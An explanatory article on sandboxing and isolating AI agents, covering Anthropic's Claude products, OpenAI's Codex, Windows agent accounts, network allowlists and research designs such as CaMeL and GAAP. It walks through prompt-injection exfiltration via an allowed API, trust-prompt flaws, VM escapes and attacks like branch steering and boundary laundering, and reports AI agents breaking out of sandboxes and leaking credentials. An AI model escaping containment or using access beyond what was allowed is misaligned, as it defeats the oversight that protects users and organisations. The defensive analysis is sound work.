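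Deciding which qube to use for each file or task may be the hardest part of using qubes for people without technical training. Suppose a shop emails an invoice to the user's personal account for a purchase that the employer will reimburse. The user must choose whether to open it in the personal qube, the work qube or a disposable one, and then move it without also transferring anything dangerous. Software could make these choices for an agent, but only if it can determine from the user's request which files and logins the task needs.

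The survey probably understates this difficulty. People who tried Qubes briefly and gave up are unlikely to have answered a long survey about it, and more than 60% of current users described themselves as IT professionals. Almost none of the respondents wanted someone else to configure the system for them. Only 5% of users were journalists, who have obvious reasons to want strong isolation and who preferred graphical tools more often than other users did.

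One respondent tried to use a prompt injection to influence how the survey was processed. It had no effect because Marczykowska-Górecka read the answers without AI.

### Microsoft's Application Guard

Microsoft tried to provide this kind of isolation without asking employees to make the decisions. Application Guard, a Windows feature, opened websites in a small virtual machine unless they were on the employer's list of trusted sites. The employee saw another Edge browser window. If a malicious site took over that browser, it could not directly reach the employee's files or the company's network.

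In late 2023 Microsoft announced that it would stop developing Application Guard for Edge, and it later removed the feature from Windows 11. The announcement gave no reason, but referred companies to a paper on Edge's other security features. By then Edge was based on Chromium and had site isolation, which needs no second operating system. Application Guard also needed a fairly powerful computer, with at least 8 GB of memory recommended, and someone had to keep the list of trusted sites up to date. For most companies, these requirements may have outweighed the extra protection.

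A list of trusted sites would also work badly for an agent. While comparing prices, the agent should open a shop the employer doesn't know in the virtual machine for untrusted sites. If the user then wants to order from that shop, the agent needs a login and payment details, which would end up in the same machine. Using a new virtual machine for each task would keep the order separate from the earlier browsing, but would require another start-up and another login.

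## Sandboxes and virtual machines built for AI agents

Application Guard isolated any website that an employer had not approved. Companies that make AI agents usually isolate all of the agent's work in a compartment called a sandbox, whatever sites or files the task involves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three designs the company uses for its Claude models and several ways they have failed. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, praised Anthropic's account because makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for users to know how far to trust them.

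Anthropic argues that failures become rarer as models improve, but can do more damage as people give agents more access. In tests, attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. Anthropic has also seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved.

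Suppose a user wants an agent to add up a folder of invoices in a spreadsheet. Anthropic's three designs differ in what else the agent can reach during the task and how closely the user has to supervise it.

### A temporary container on a server

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, Claude runs code in a system container on Anthropic's servers. For example, a user can upload invoices and Claude will write a program that adds them up. Files in the container last only for that session. Claude can use the uploaded files and any online services the user has connected, but it can't reach the user's own computer.

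Many customers' containers run on the same infrastructure, so Anthropic mainly has to protect customers from each other and its own systems from customers. It adds gVisor, a program that handles most of the containers' requests before they reach the shared kernel, so code inside a container has fewer ways to attack the kernel. Before launch, Anthropic's reviewers spent most of their time on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, such as the network configuration and the logins between internal services.

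A container starts quickly, and the user doesn't have to approve anything. But Claude can't look for an invoice the user forgot to upload, and it has no lasting workspace for a project that takes several days.

### A sandbox on the user's computer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer and can use its files, command line and network. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people become inattentive after seeing many prompts. Users approved about 93% of the prompts.

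A careful user would also have approved 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless, so that figure doesn't prove that users were careless. The share of harmful requests that users approved would be a better measure, but Anthropic does not give it.

Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, the agent can read files, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default. Because the agent can work within these limits without asking, permission prompts fell by 84%, and those that remain are more likely to concern something unusual.

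This sandbox adds little delay because no second operating system has to start. However, the agent that adds up the invoices may still be able to read private files elsewhere on the computer, so keeping them private depends largely on the network restriction. A privileged part of Claude Code also stays outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether to enforce it. Hidden instructions, or a tired user's click, can lead it to run a command without the sandbox. Users who want more protection can run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine, two of the options in Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*.

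Experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to let it work and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise one agent, but the user has to notice problems in time. Anthropic expects that to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

Anthropic also uses another model for some approvals, in what it calls auto mode. This classifier blocks about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because it misses the remaining overeager actions, Anthropic recommends auto mode as an addition to a sandbox, not as a replacement.

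### Prompts that ask users to trust a folder

Developers often download projects written by strangers. These projects can include settings that make a coding agent run a program automatically, so Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had consented. During start-up, Claude Code processed material from the project folder before it showed the consent prompt. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records one such flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.111. The fix in all three cases was to wait until the user had accepted the prompt before processing the project's settings.

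*CVE-2026-33068*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a similar mistake. Claude Code read a project's permission settings before it decided whether to show the trust prompt, so the author of a malicious project could suppress the prompt and, in effect, make the trust decision for the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53.

A trust prompt may not tell the user much, even if it appears at the right time. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, newer versions of Claude Code ask whether the user created or trusts the project, and the default answer is yes. An earlier version warned that the project could run code, and it let the user trust the folder while keeping its helper programs off. Anthropic later removed that option. Google's Gemini CLI lists the helper programs by name, so a careful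 user can check them.

In several other cases the prompt was misleading. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that the security company Wiz found approval dialogs that showed a harmless file name when the agent was about to edit a sensitive file, so a user who read the dialog carefully could still have approved the wrong edit. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had released no fix when Wiz published them, and Anthropic disputed the finding about Claude Code.

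### A virtual machine on the user's computer

Anthropic designed its third product, Claude Cowork, for office workers. They may not be able to tell a safe command from a dangerous one, so asking them to approve commands would offer little protection. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The user chose a folder to share with the virtual machine, and passwords and other credentials stayed outside it.

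An agent hijacked by a malicious invoice could damage the other invoices in the shared folder but, according to Anthropic, could not reach the rest of the user's files. The user did not need to understand any commands but had to wait for a second operating system to start.

At first, the virtual machine also contained the agent loop, the program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action and carries it out. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, because no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem.

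It also moved the local programs that give the agent extra tools out of the virtual machine. They had been hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed to work with a database or other software on the user's computer.

Anthropic says moving the agent loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts any code that Claude runs. That seems somewhat optimistic, since the agent loop now reads and writes files and fetches web pages directly on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Cowork's own permission system decides what the loop can access, and a mistake in that system could expose files even if the hypervisor worked perfectly.

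Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, each in a temporary sandbox, and the local virtual machine remains only for existing desktop users. Claude requests files on the user's computer through the desktop app, which gives it access only to folders the user has connected. Cloud sessions avoid the wait for a local virtual machine, but Anthropic's servers process every file the agent opens, and the agent loses access to the user's computer when the app is offline.

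### What security teams can see

Many companies monitor employees' computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which checks for suspicious behaviour by programs. Security teams at these companies that evaluated Cowork asked why EDR software could not monitor the agent's actions. The whole virtual machine appears to EDR software as a single process, and the software cannot inspect the programs inside.

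Anthropic lets administrators export event logs, but concedes that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. A company could learn from the logs that an agent had copied its customer records, but only after the records had left. Moving sessions to the cloud has not solved this problem, because they then run outside the company's computers.

An agent in an operating-system sandbox may be easier to monitor because it runs as an ordinary program on the host. But a record that the agent opened a file does not show whether it was following the user's request or instructions in a malicious invoice. Investigators would also need the agent's conversation, which may contain private information.

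### OpenAI's coding agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also runs in the cloud or on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that cloud tasks have two phases. In the first, a setup script can use the internet and any passwords or keys the developer has supplied, for example to download software from a private store. OpenAI then removes these secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default.

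This order of work protects well against hidden instructions, because a hijacked agent cannot leak a key that is no longer there. It is less convenient when the agent needs the key for the task itself, for example to test a program that uses a paid online service.

On the user's computer, Codex uses the same operating-system tools as Claude Code on macOS and Linux. Like Claude Code, it has no network access by default and can write only in the project folder. Codex also makes some folders in the project read-only, including the one that holds its own settings. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to leave behind settings that would affect the next session.

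Users can have a reviewing agent answer permission requests for them. It looks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not go ahead. The reviewer checks only requests that already need approval, such as requests to leave the sandbox, and each review uses extra model calls.

OpenAI warns against relying too much on a container around Codex. If a developer switches off the inner sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. For developers who build their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computing environments such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users or tasks that must not share data.

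Codex can send companies detailed records of its tool use and approvals, but this is off by default. OpenAI also hides the text of users' requests in these records unless a company chooses to include it. This protects private source code, but it could make it harder to tell whether a user or a hidden instruction caused an action.

### Microsoft's separate accounts for agents

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview that gives each agent its own user account and desktop, so the user can keep using the computer while the agent works. An administrator has to turn the feature on. Microsoft says this form of isolation is more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine, though the agent and the user still share a kernel.

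The agent can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Early versions of the preview granted this access when an administrator turned the feature on. By December 2025, Windows required the user's permission first, and the user could set each agent's access to always allowed, never allowed or allowed only after a prompt.

The setting appears to treat the six folders as a group, which is a broad permission for an agent that needs only some invoices, because many people keep nearly all their personal documents there. The agent can also use applications installed for every user and open folders that all accounts can read, so a new account alone does not create an empty compartment.

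Microsoft makes two promises about its agent workspace that makers of browser profiles generally do not. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that the workspace rests on recognised security boundaries, which Microsoft will defend under its usual rules for security fixes. Microsoft also says that administrators can use their existing account and event-log tools to observe what agents do. A company that has to monitor its computers closely might reasonably prefer this to a stronger boundary that hides agents' activity from its monitoring software.

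In the preview, Windows would not sleep while the agent had an active conversation, and it could warn users who tried to shut down that someone else was still using the computer.

### Controlling network access

An agent that works mostly on local files may still need the internet to install software or look something up. An egress allowlist lists the network destinations that code inside a compartment may contact. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, typically enforces the list by refusing requests to any other destination.

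Sandboxes differ in how much internet access they allow by default. Codex's cloud agents start with none, while E2B's *Internet access* explains that the company's sandboxes can reach the whole internet unless the developer restricts them. E2B's default avoids blocked downloads, but developers who never change it get no protection from network restrictions.

Writing a good allowlist can take trial and error because one software package may depend on others from several sites. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains, including GitHub, Google and Microsoft. Developers can also limit the agent to request types that normally only read data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request can still carry private information in its web address.

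According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company lets its own Codex agents reach the destinations it expects them to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This makes the list of allowed destinations easier to maintain, but it brings back permission prompts, and a developer may not know whether an unfamiliar domain is safe.

Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, because Cowork needs it to use the model. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 2026) describes how the security company PromptArmor showed that this access could leak data. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account.

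The proxy had correctly confirmed that the traffic was going to Anthropic, and the virtual machine had confined the agent to its assigned folder. In the invoice example, a dishonest supplier could have obtained all the other suppliers' invoices without breaking any boundary.

Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that destination, whereas it used to think of the list as a filter on destinations. When it allowed its own interface so that Cowork could use Claude, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. OpenAI's ready-made list also permits a lot, since it includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files.

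To fix the leak, Anthropic put another proxy inside the virtual machine. It accepts requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The proxy is inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's traffic from other customers' traffic.

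This fix would be hard for other developers to copy for a service they do not run, because they may not be able to tell which account a request will reach. A proxy inside the compartment is also closer to a hijacked agent than one outside it. In Cowork's newer cloud sessions, all traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which Anthropic says the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan start with no network access.

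After Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in an internal test, Anthropic likewise concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented it. But the filter that enforces an allowlist can also have flaws. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data beyond the approved destinations. The researchers said in October that Vercel did not yet know how to fix the flaw, and that they had found no evidence of anyone exploiting it.

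### Whether home-made parts fail first

Anthropic concludes from its failures that developers should be wary of parts they build themselves. It says that its own proxy and start-up code failed, while the hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux feature that restricts a program's requests to the kernel all held. This makes sense, because many researchers and attackers have already tested the standard parts. But Anthropic was describing its own products, and attackers had less reason to look for a flaw in the hypervisor while they could get data out through the proxy.

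Several later findings about Cowork fit the claim. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* describes a check that covered the presence and version of the virtual machine's disk image but not its contents. A program already running on the user's Mac could therefore alter the image so that its own code ran whenever the virtual machine started. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the Windows version has weaknesses in the service that manages the virtual machine and in how Cowork applies its allowlist.

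Anthropic does not consider the Windows weaknesses a security issue, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the computer to exploit them. This objection is reasonable if the attacker can read the user's files anyway. But the findings show that both the service and the allowlist can fail even when the hypervisor works.

A July case is harder to classify. Anthropic said in May that Cowork's virtual machine could see only the chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that on Macs, the virtual machine had a writable connection to the host's files, meant only for its administrator account. Researchers at Accomplish AI used a Linux kernel flaw to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine, which let the agent read and change files all over the Mac.

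The Linux kernel is among the most thoroughly tested software, but it had a flaw too. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that the kernel's developers had patched the flaw in mid-June, and that the researchers estimated about half a million users had been exposed. Anthropic classed the researchers' report as "informative" and issued no specific patch, though the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. If the virtual machine had been connected only to the chosen folder, the kernel flaw would have exposed much less.

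In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had broken out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the sandbox had no direct internet access and that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a third-party commercial product that the test environment used to store copies of software packages.

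According to the contents page of OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used Artifactory in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Artifactory was a standard product but not a good boundary. It was a shared mechanism of the kind that Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise.

A ready-made test environment doesn't guarantee isolation either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, reports three cases in which Claude reached the internet from, or while working with, another company's environment and gained access to real organisations' systems.

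Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against trusting standard components. A researcher asked an agent using GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from an ordinary Linux virtual machine. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first crashed the host before finishing. The last worked even after the researcher installed the latest versions of the main virtual-machine software, because the agent found new flaws.

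| Case | What failed | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork, approved domain | Network proxy | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, trust prompts | Start-up code | Anthropic |
| Cowork on Mac, disk image | Integrity check | Anthropic |
| Cowork on Windows | Virtual-machine service and allowlist handling | Anthropic |
| Cowork on Mac, July | Linux kernel and file sharing | Linux developers and Anthropic |
| Vercel Sandbox | Network filter | Probably Vercel |
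| OpenAI's test environment | Package store | Outside supplier |
| Trail of Bits' test | Virtual-machine software and Linux kernel | Open-source developers |

The table shows that home-made parts have failed often, but not that they fail at a higher rate, because nobody has published how many are in use or how much effort people have put into attacking them. Four of the eight cases also come from one company's own code, and that company has been unusually open about its mistakes.

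I would still follow Anthropic's advice, but choose standard parts for their small size and restricted access as well as their reputation. Trail of Bits' agent also attacked Firecracker, virtual-machine software designed to offer few features an attacker could exploit. The agent froze the host computer through kernel flaws that already had patches. It did not escape, but Trail of Bits thinks it might have with more time.

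## Splitting one agent into isolated parts

A sandbox or virtual machine puts a boundary around the whole agent. Inside it, one model usually both reads text from strangers and decides how to use the user's logins. Researchers have tried to separate these jobs by putting boundaries inside the agent.

Suppose an attacker has hidden instructions in annual_report.pdf, a file in a user's cloud drive, and the user asks an agent to email John Doe a summary of it. IsolateGPT, CaMeL and GAAP are three agent designs with internal boundaries. They differ in which part of the agent reads the file, what that part can pass on, and what has to happen before the email is sent.

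### A separate model for each app

An assistant with connected apps typically loads every app's description and results into one model's context, so one app can influence how the model treats another. For *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built such an assistant and connected it to two invented ride-hailing apps. One app included an instruction to add $10 to the other's fares, and the model followed it. In another test, which had no attacker, a user had told a health app about recent heart surgery, and the assistant passed this on to a travel app when the user booked a flight.

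IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, model and memory, which together form a "spoke". Spokes can message each other only through a hub, which has a planning model and a record of the user's earlier conversations. The programs that carry the messages contain no language model, so they cannot follow hidden instructions.

The request for a summary would go through these steps:

1. The hub's planner sees the user's request, earlier conversations and the apps' descriptions, but not the file. It chooses the email app as the main app and the cloud drive as a helper.
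2. With the user's permission, the hub sends the request to the email spoke. The model there works out that it needs a file from elsewhere.
3. The hub tells the email spoke what format a file request must have, then relays the request to the cloud drive's spoke and the file's text back. The user has to approve both messages.
4. The email spoke's model writes the summary, and the user has to approve the email before the app sends it.

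If an app asks for help that the hub's plan did not include, the permission dialog shows a warning. Wu and colleagues argue that attackers would find it hard to manipulate this warning, because the hub makes its plan from the user's request and vetted app descriptions before any app runs.

The format check works well for a date or a number, but the text of a report can contain anything. So in step 3, the hidden instructions reach the email spoke's model, which has access to the user's mailbox. The instructions cannot make the model fetch more files without another approval, but they might make it add a private message to the summary. Wu and colleagues aimed to stop attacks from spreading between apps and left attacks within one app out of scope.

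In tests with GPT-4, 20.2% of 1,598 attacks succeeded without isolation. With isolation, an attack could succeed only if the user gave permission. A permission dialog appeared in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning. The study did not measure how often users would approve despite the warning, but the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw in Claude Code suggests that some would.

On 103 ordinary requests, IsolateGPT's answers were about as good as those of the assistant without isolation. Isolation added less than 30% to the time for three-quarters of the requests. Requests that used one app took 39 seconds on average, compared with 32 without isolation, but those that used several took 65 seconds, compared with 30. In a sample of requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much. The times exclude any wait for permission, because the test software granted it automatically.

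### A planner that never sees the file

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the file away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's planner takes the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the summary, the program might look like this:

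```
report = read_file("annual_report.pdf")
summary = reader("Summarise this report", report)
send_email(to="john.doe@example.com", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It opens the file only after the planner has finished. A second model, the reader, receives the file's text but has no tools, and its answer becomes the value of "summary". If the hidden instructions in the file tell the reader to send the report to a competitor, the reader can write something false or strange in the summary, but the program has no line that contacts the competitor.

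A fixed program can still send data to the wrong place. If the program had to find John's address in a document, an attacker who could edit that document could substitute another address. CaMeL therefore also uses information-flow tracking, which follows data through a program. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments and on the values they came from, then allows or denies the call.

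*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that blocks an email based on private data if the recipient may not read that data. This policy would let the summary go to John if he may read the report, but not to a stranger whose address an attacker planted. SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to trace sources, but CaMeL's interpreter determines them from the program, so hidden text cannot make it omit a label.

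Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as banking and office work, and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that no attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

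AgentDojo suits CaMeL because its requests tend to be clear and its tools return organised data. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is a harder case, since its next click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The reader looks at the screen and reports whether the notice is there and where to click. An average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo.

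The isolated agent lost much of its usefulness. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation, the same model paired with a separate planner completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. Foerster and colleagues base their headline claim, that the design retains up to 57% of performance, on the second figure. They acknowledge that this assumes someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

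Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. They also tried Fides, a Microsoft design that calls the planner again after every step but hides untrusted results from it. Fides completed a similar number of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens.

### Permission for each piece of data

CaMeL relies on the planner to write a reasonable program and on the user's request to be free of attacks. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) make neither assumption in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*. Their system, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), is designed to work even if an attacker controls the model and everything it reads. But it guarantees less than CaMeL does, only that private data will not go to anyone the user has not approved.

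For the summary, GAAP's planner receives the request and the names of stored private items, such as "John's email address", but not their values. It writes a plan in a small language of tool calls and "if" statements. The interpreter opens the report and labels its text with the file's location. An isolated reader can summarise the text only if the user has agreed to share the file with the company that runs the model. The summary keeps the report's label.

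Before the email goes out, GAAP works out *D*, the set of private items that could have influenced it, and *P*, the set of parties who would receive them. It allows the call only if

(*d*, *p*) ∈ *A*, for every *d* in *D* and every *p* in *P*

Here *A* is the set of permissions the user has given. If a pair is not in *A* and the user has not already refused it, GAAP prompts the user for permission, for example to send the contents of annual_report.pdf to John's address, and it can save the answer for next time. A hijacked model could write a plan that sends the report to a competitor, but the user would then see a prompt naming the competitor.

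To find *P*, GAAP needs annotations describing who receives the data from each tool and what the tool might return later. Without them, it would have to ask the user whether to share all their files with everyone the mail server can reach. Stanley and colleagues expect volunteers to write and check these annotations in public, so a mistake in one could weaken the guarantee for many users.

GAAP also keeps a log of disclosures, so it can label data based on what the agent shared earlier, whereas CaMeL's labels last only as long as one program. Suppose the agent gives an airline the user's passport number at check-in, and the user later asks the agent to forward the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP labels the confirmation with the passport number, because the airline may have included the number there.

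Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked them all. Each kind succeeded on at least some tasks against an undefended agent. Five kinds got past a second model that judged each action, and five got past Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes a policy for each request.

When there was no attack, GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the undefended agent. It performed about as well on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to change course. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks, probably because it has to write its whole program in advance. GAAP's planner can look at selected results and write a new plan, and everything the new plan does carries the labels of those results.

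This flexibility raised the cost of running both benchmarks from $28.25 to $80.78 and the average time per task from 28 to 188 seconds. In a separate test on 100 tasks, saving the user's answers reduced the number of questions GAAP asked from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, and from 57 to 7 on one task.

GAAP would not stop a hijacked agent from deleting the report or booking the wrong flight, because neither action discloses private data. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects the agent's actions, as CaMeL does.

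### False answers in a valid plan

A reader without tools can still influence what the agent does, because the plan uses its answers. In one of GAAP's tests, the plan called the reader to find the latest email about resetting a password. The reader chose a message from an unsafe address, and the plan used that address without checking it.

Limiting the reader to yes or no makes it harder for an attacker to pass instructions through it, but the answer can still be false. Foerster and colleagues call the resulting attack "branch steering". In one test, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan had a step for dismissing such notices, so the reader returned the advertisement's position, and the agent clicked on it and was taken to the attacker's site.

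Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code proved unreliable as a defence, as did asking a second model to check the reader's answer. CaMeL's policies would be little help here because they can detect an email to a stranger but not a harmful click. The same click could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen.

Foerster and colleagues, who include two of CaMeL's designers, reply that the attacker is still limited to actions in the plan. A false answer cannot add a bank transfer to a plan for looking up a recipe. An attacker would need several consistent false answers to redirect a transfer the user requested, but only one to manipulate a routine step such as closing a cookie notice. Limiting the attacker to planned actions usefully limits the damage. Users can also inspect a plan before it runs, though few people would want to read one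 with 40 branches.

The labels can also be incomplete. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a gap in CaMeL's tracking when a program branch does not run. Suppose a program changes a variable from "no" to "yes" only if a private message mentions redundancies. If the variable is still "no", that reveals that the message does not mention them, but CaMeL does not label the variable because the line that would have changed it never ran.

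*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies the same problem with computer-checked proofs. It proves that one sample plan is secure no matter how the reader behaves, but shows that labels that ignore branches cannot protect every plan. An attacker who sees the details of refused requests may also learn private information from them.

GAAP deals with both problems. It labels everything the plan does between a branch and the point where the paths rejoin. When it refuses a call, it returns a labelled error and lets the plan continue, so an attacker cannot learn anything from a sudden stop. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers had themselves demonstrated two such side channels, one using program errors.

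None of this would protect John from a summary with false profit figures. CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that only change the text a person reads. This exclusion may be reasonable for a security mechanism, but John could still make a bad decision because of the summary.

### When one agent instructs another

Developers increasingly have a main agent give instructions to specialised subagents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a group is secure if each agent uses CaMeL. They asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. One subagent could read the applicant database and another could send messages. The database contained hidden instructions to email the data to an outside address.

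The database subagent and the main agent both handled the text correctly, since neither planner saw it. The main agent's program then put the summary into a sentence asking the messaging subagent to send it to Julie. The messaging subagent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its planner trusted the instructions hidden in it. The planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outsider.

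Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They had turned off CaMeL's data policies for the experiment, but turning them on might not have helped, because the messaging subagent had no record that part of its request came from the database. Their mathematical analysis suggests that, under mild assumptions, CaMeL's protection of the action sequence fails for any such group in which at least one tool returns untrusted data.

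Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The subagent's planner can read the instruction to message Julie but not the summary, which arrives as a labelled value that only the running program can use. In tests on an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

The small difference between the last two figures means that separate CaMeL agents already stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks. But an attacker who knows how the agents pass on work can exploit the remaining gap. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

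### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these success rates come from attacks that researchers wrote before they knew which defence they would face. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such tests have misled the field before. Researchers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of twelve defences meant to train models to resist hidden instructions or to filter those instructions out. When other researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%.

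In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. The attack targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as routine and already authorised.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
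|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one attack design, so a better attack might still work. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls, and the agent completed far fewer tasks.

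*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test in the same month, with ten defences and five models. An attacking model repeatedly rewrote the hidden instructions, using only feedback on whether each version had worked. PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, let through 28% of these adaptive attacks. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the standard attacks on that agent, only Progent also stopped nearly all the adaptive ones.

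Together, the two studies give some support to the idea that rules enforced outside the model are harder to beat than filters. Narisetty and colleagues left testing CaMeL for later work, while Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plans of their CaMeL-based agent. That attacker could steer the agent between existing actions but could not add new ones, so an adaptive attacker's success may depend mostly on how much the plan already allows.

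### What users still have to decide

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a message said. Such a request gives an isolated planner little information to plan with. If the user asks the agent to carry out the recommendations in annual_report.pdf, the planner cannot write the steps without knowing what the file recommends.

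In a milder example from Narisetty and colleagues, the agent reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the user's calendar. A planner can prepare for this, but a stranger's text still has to cause an action. CaMeL asks the user to approve the action, which brings back approval fatigue.

CaMeL also treats everything the user types as trusted. If the user copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into the request, the planner will read any instructions hidden there. GAAP treats the request as untrusted but does not protect private data in it, so users have to write "my date of birth" instead of the date. People used to chatting with an assistant may find that hard to remember.

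Wu and colleagues call this extra effort a necessary trade-off. Both IsolateGPT and GAAP let users save permissions. Stanley and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the user's preferences could answer some of GAAP's questions, but they concede that GAAP would then lose its guarantee.

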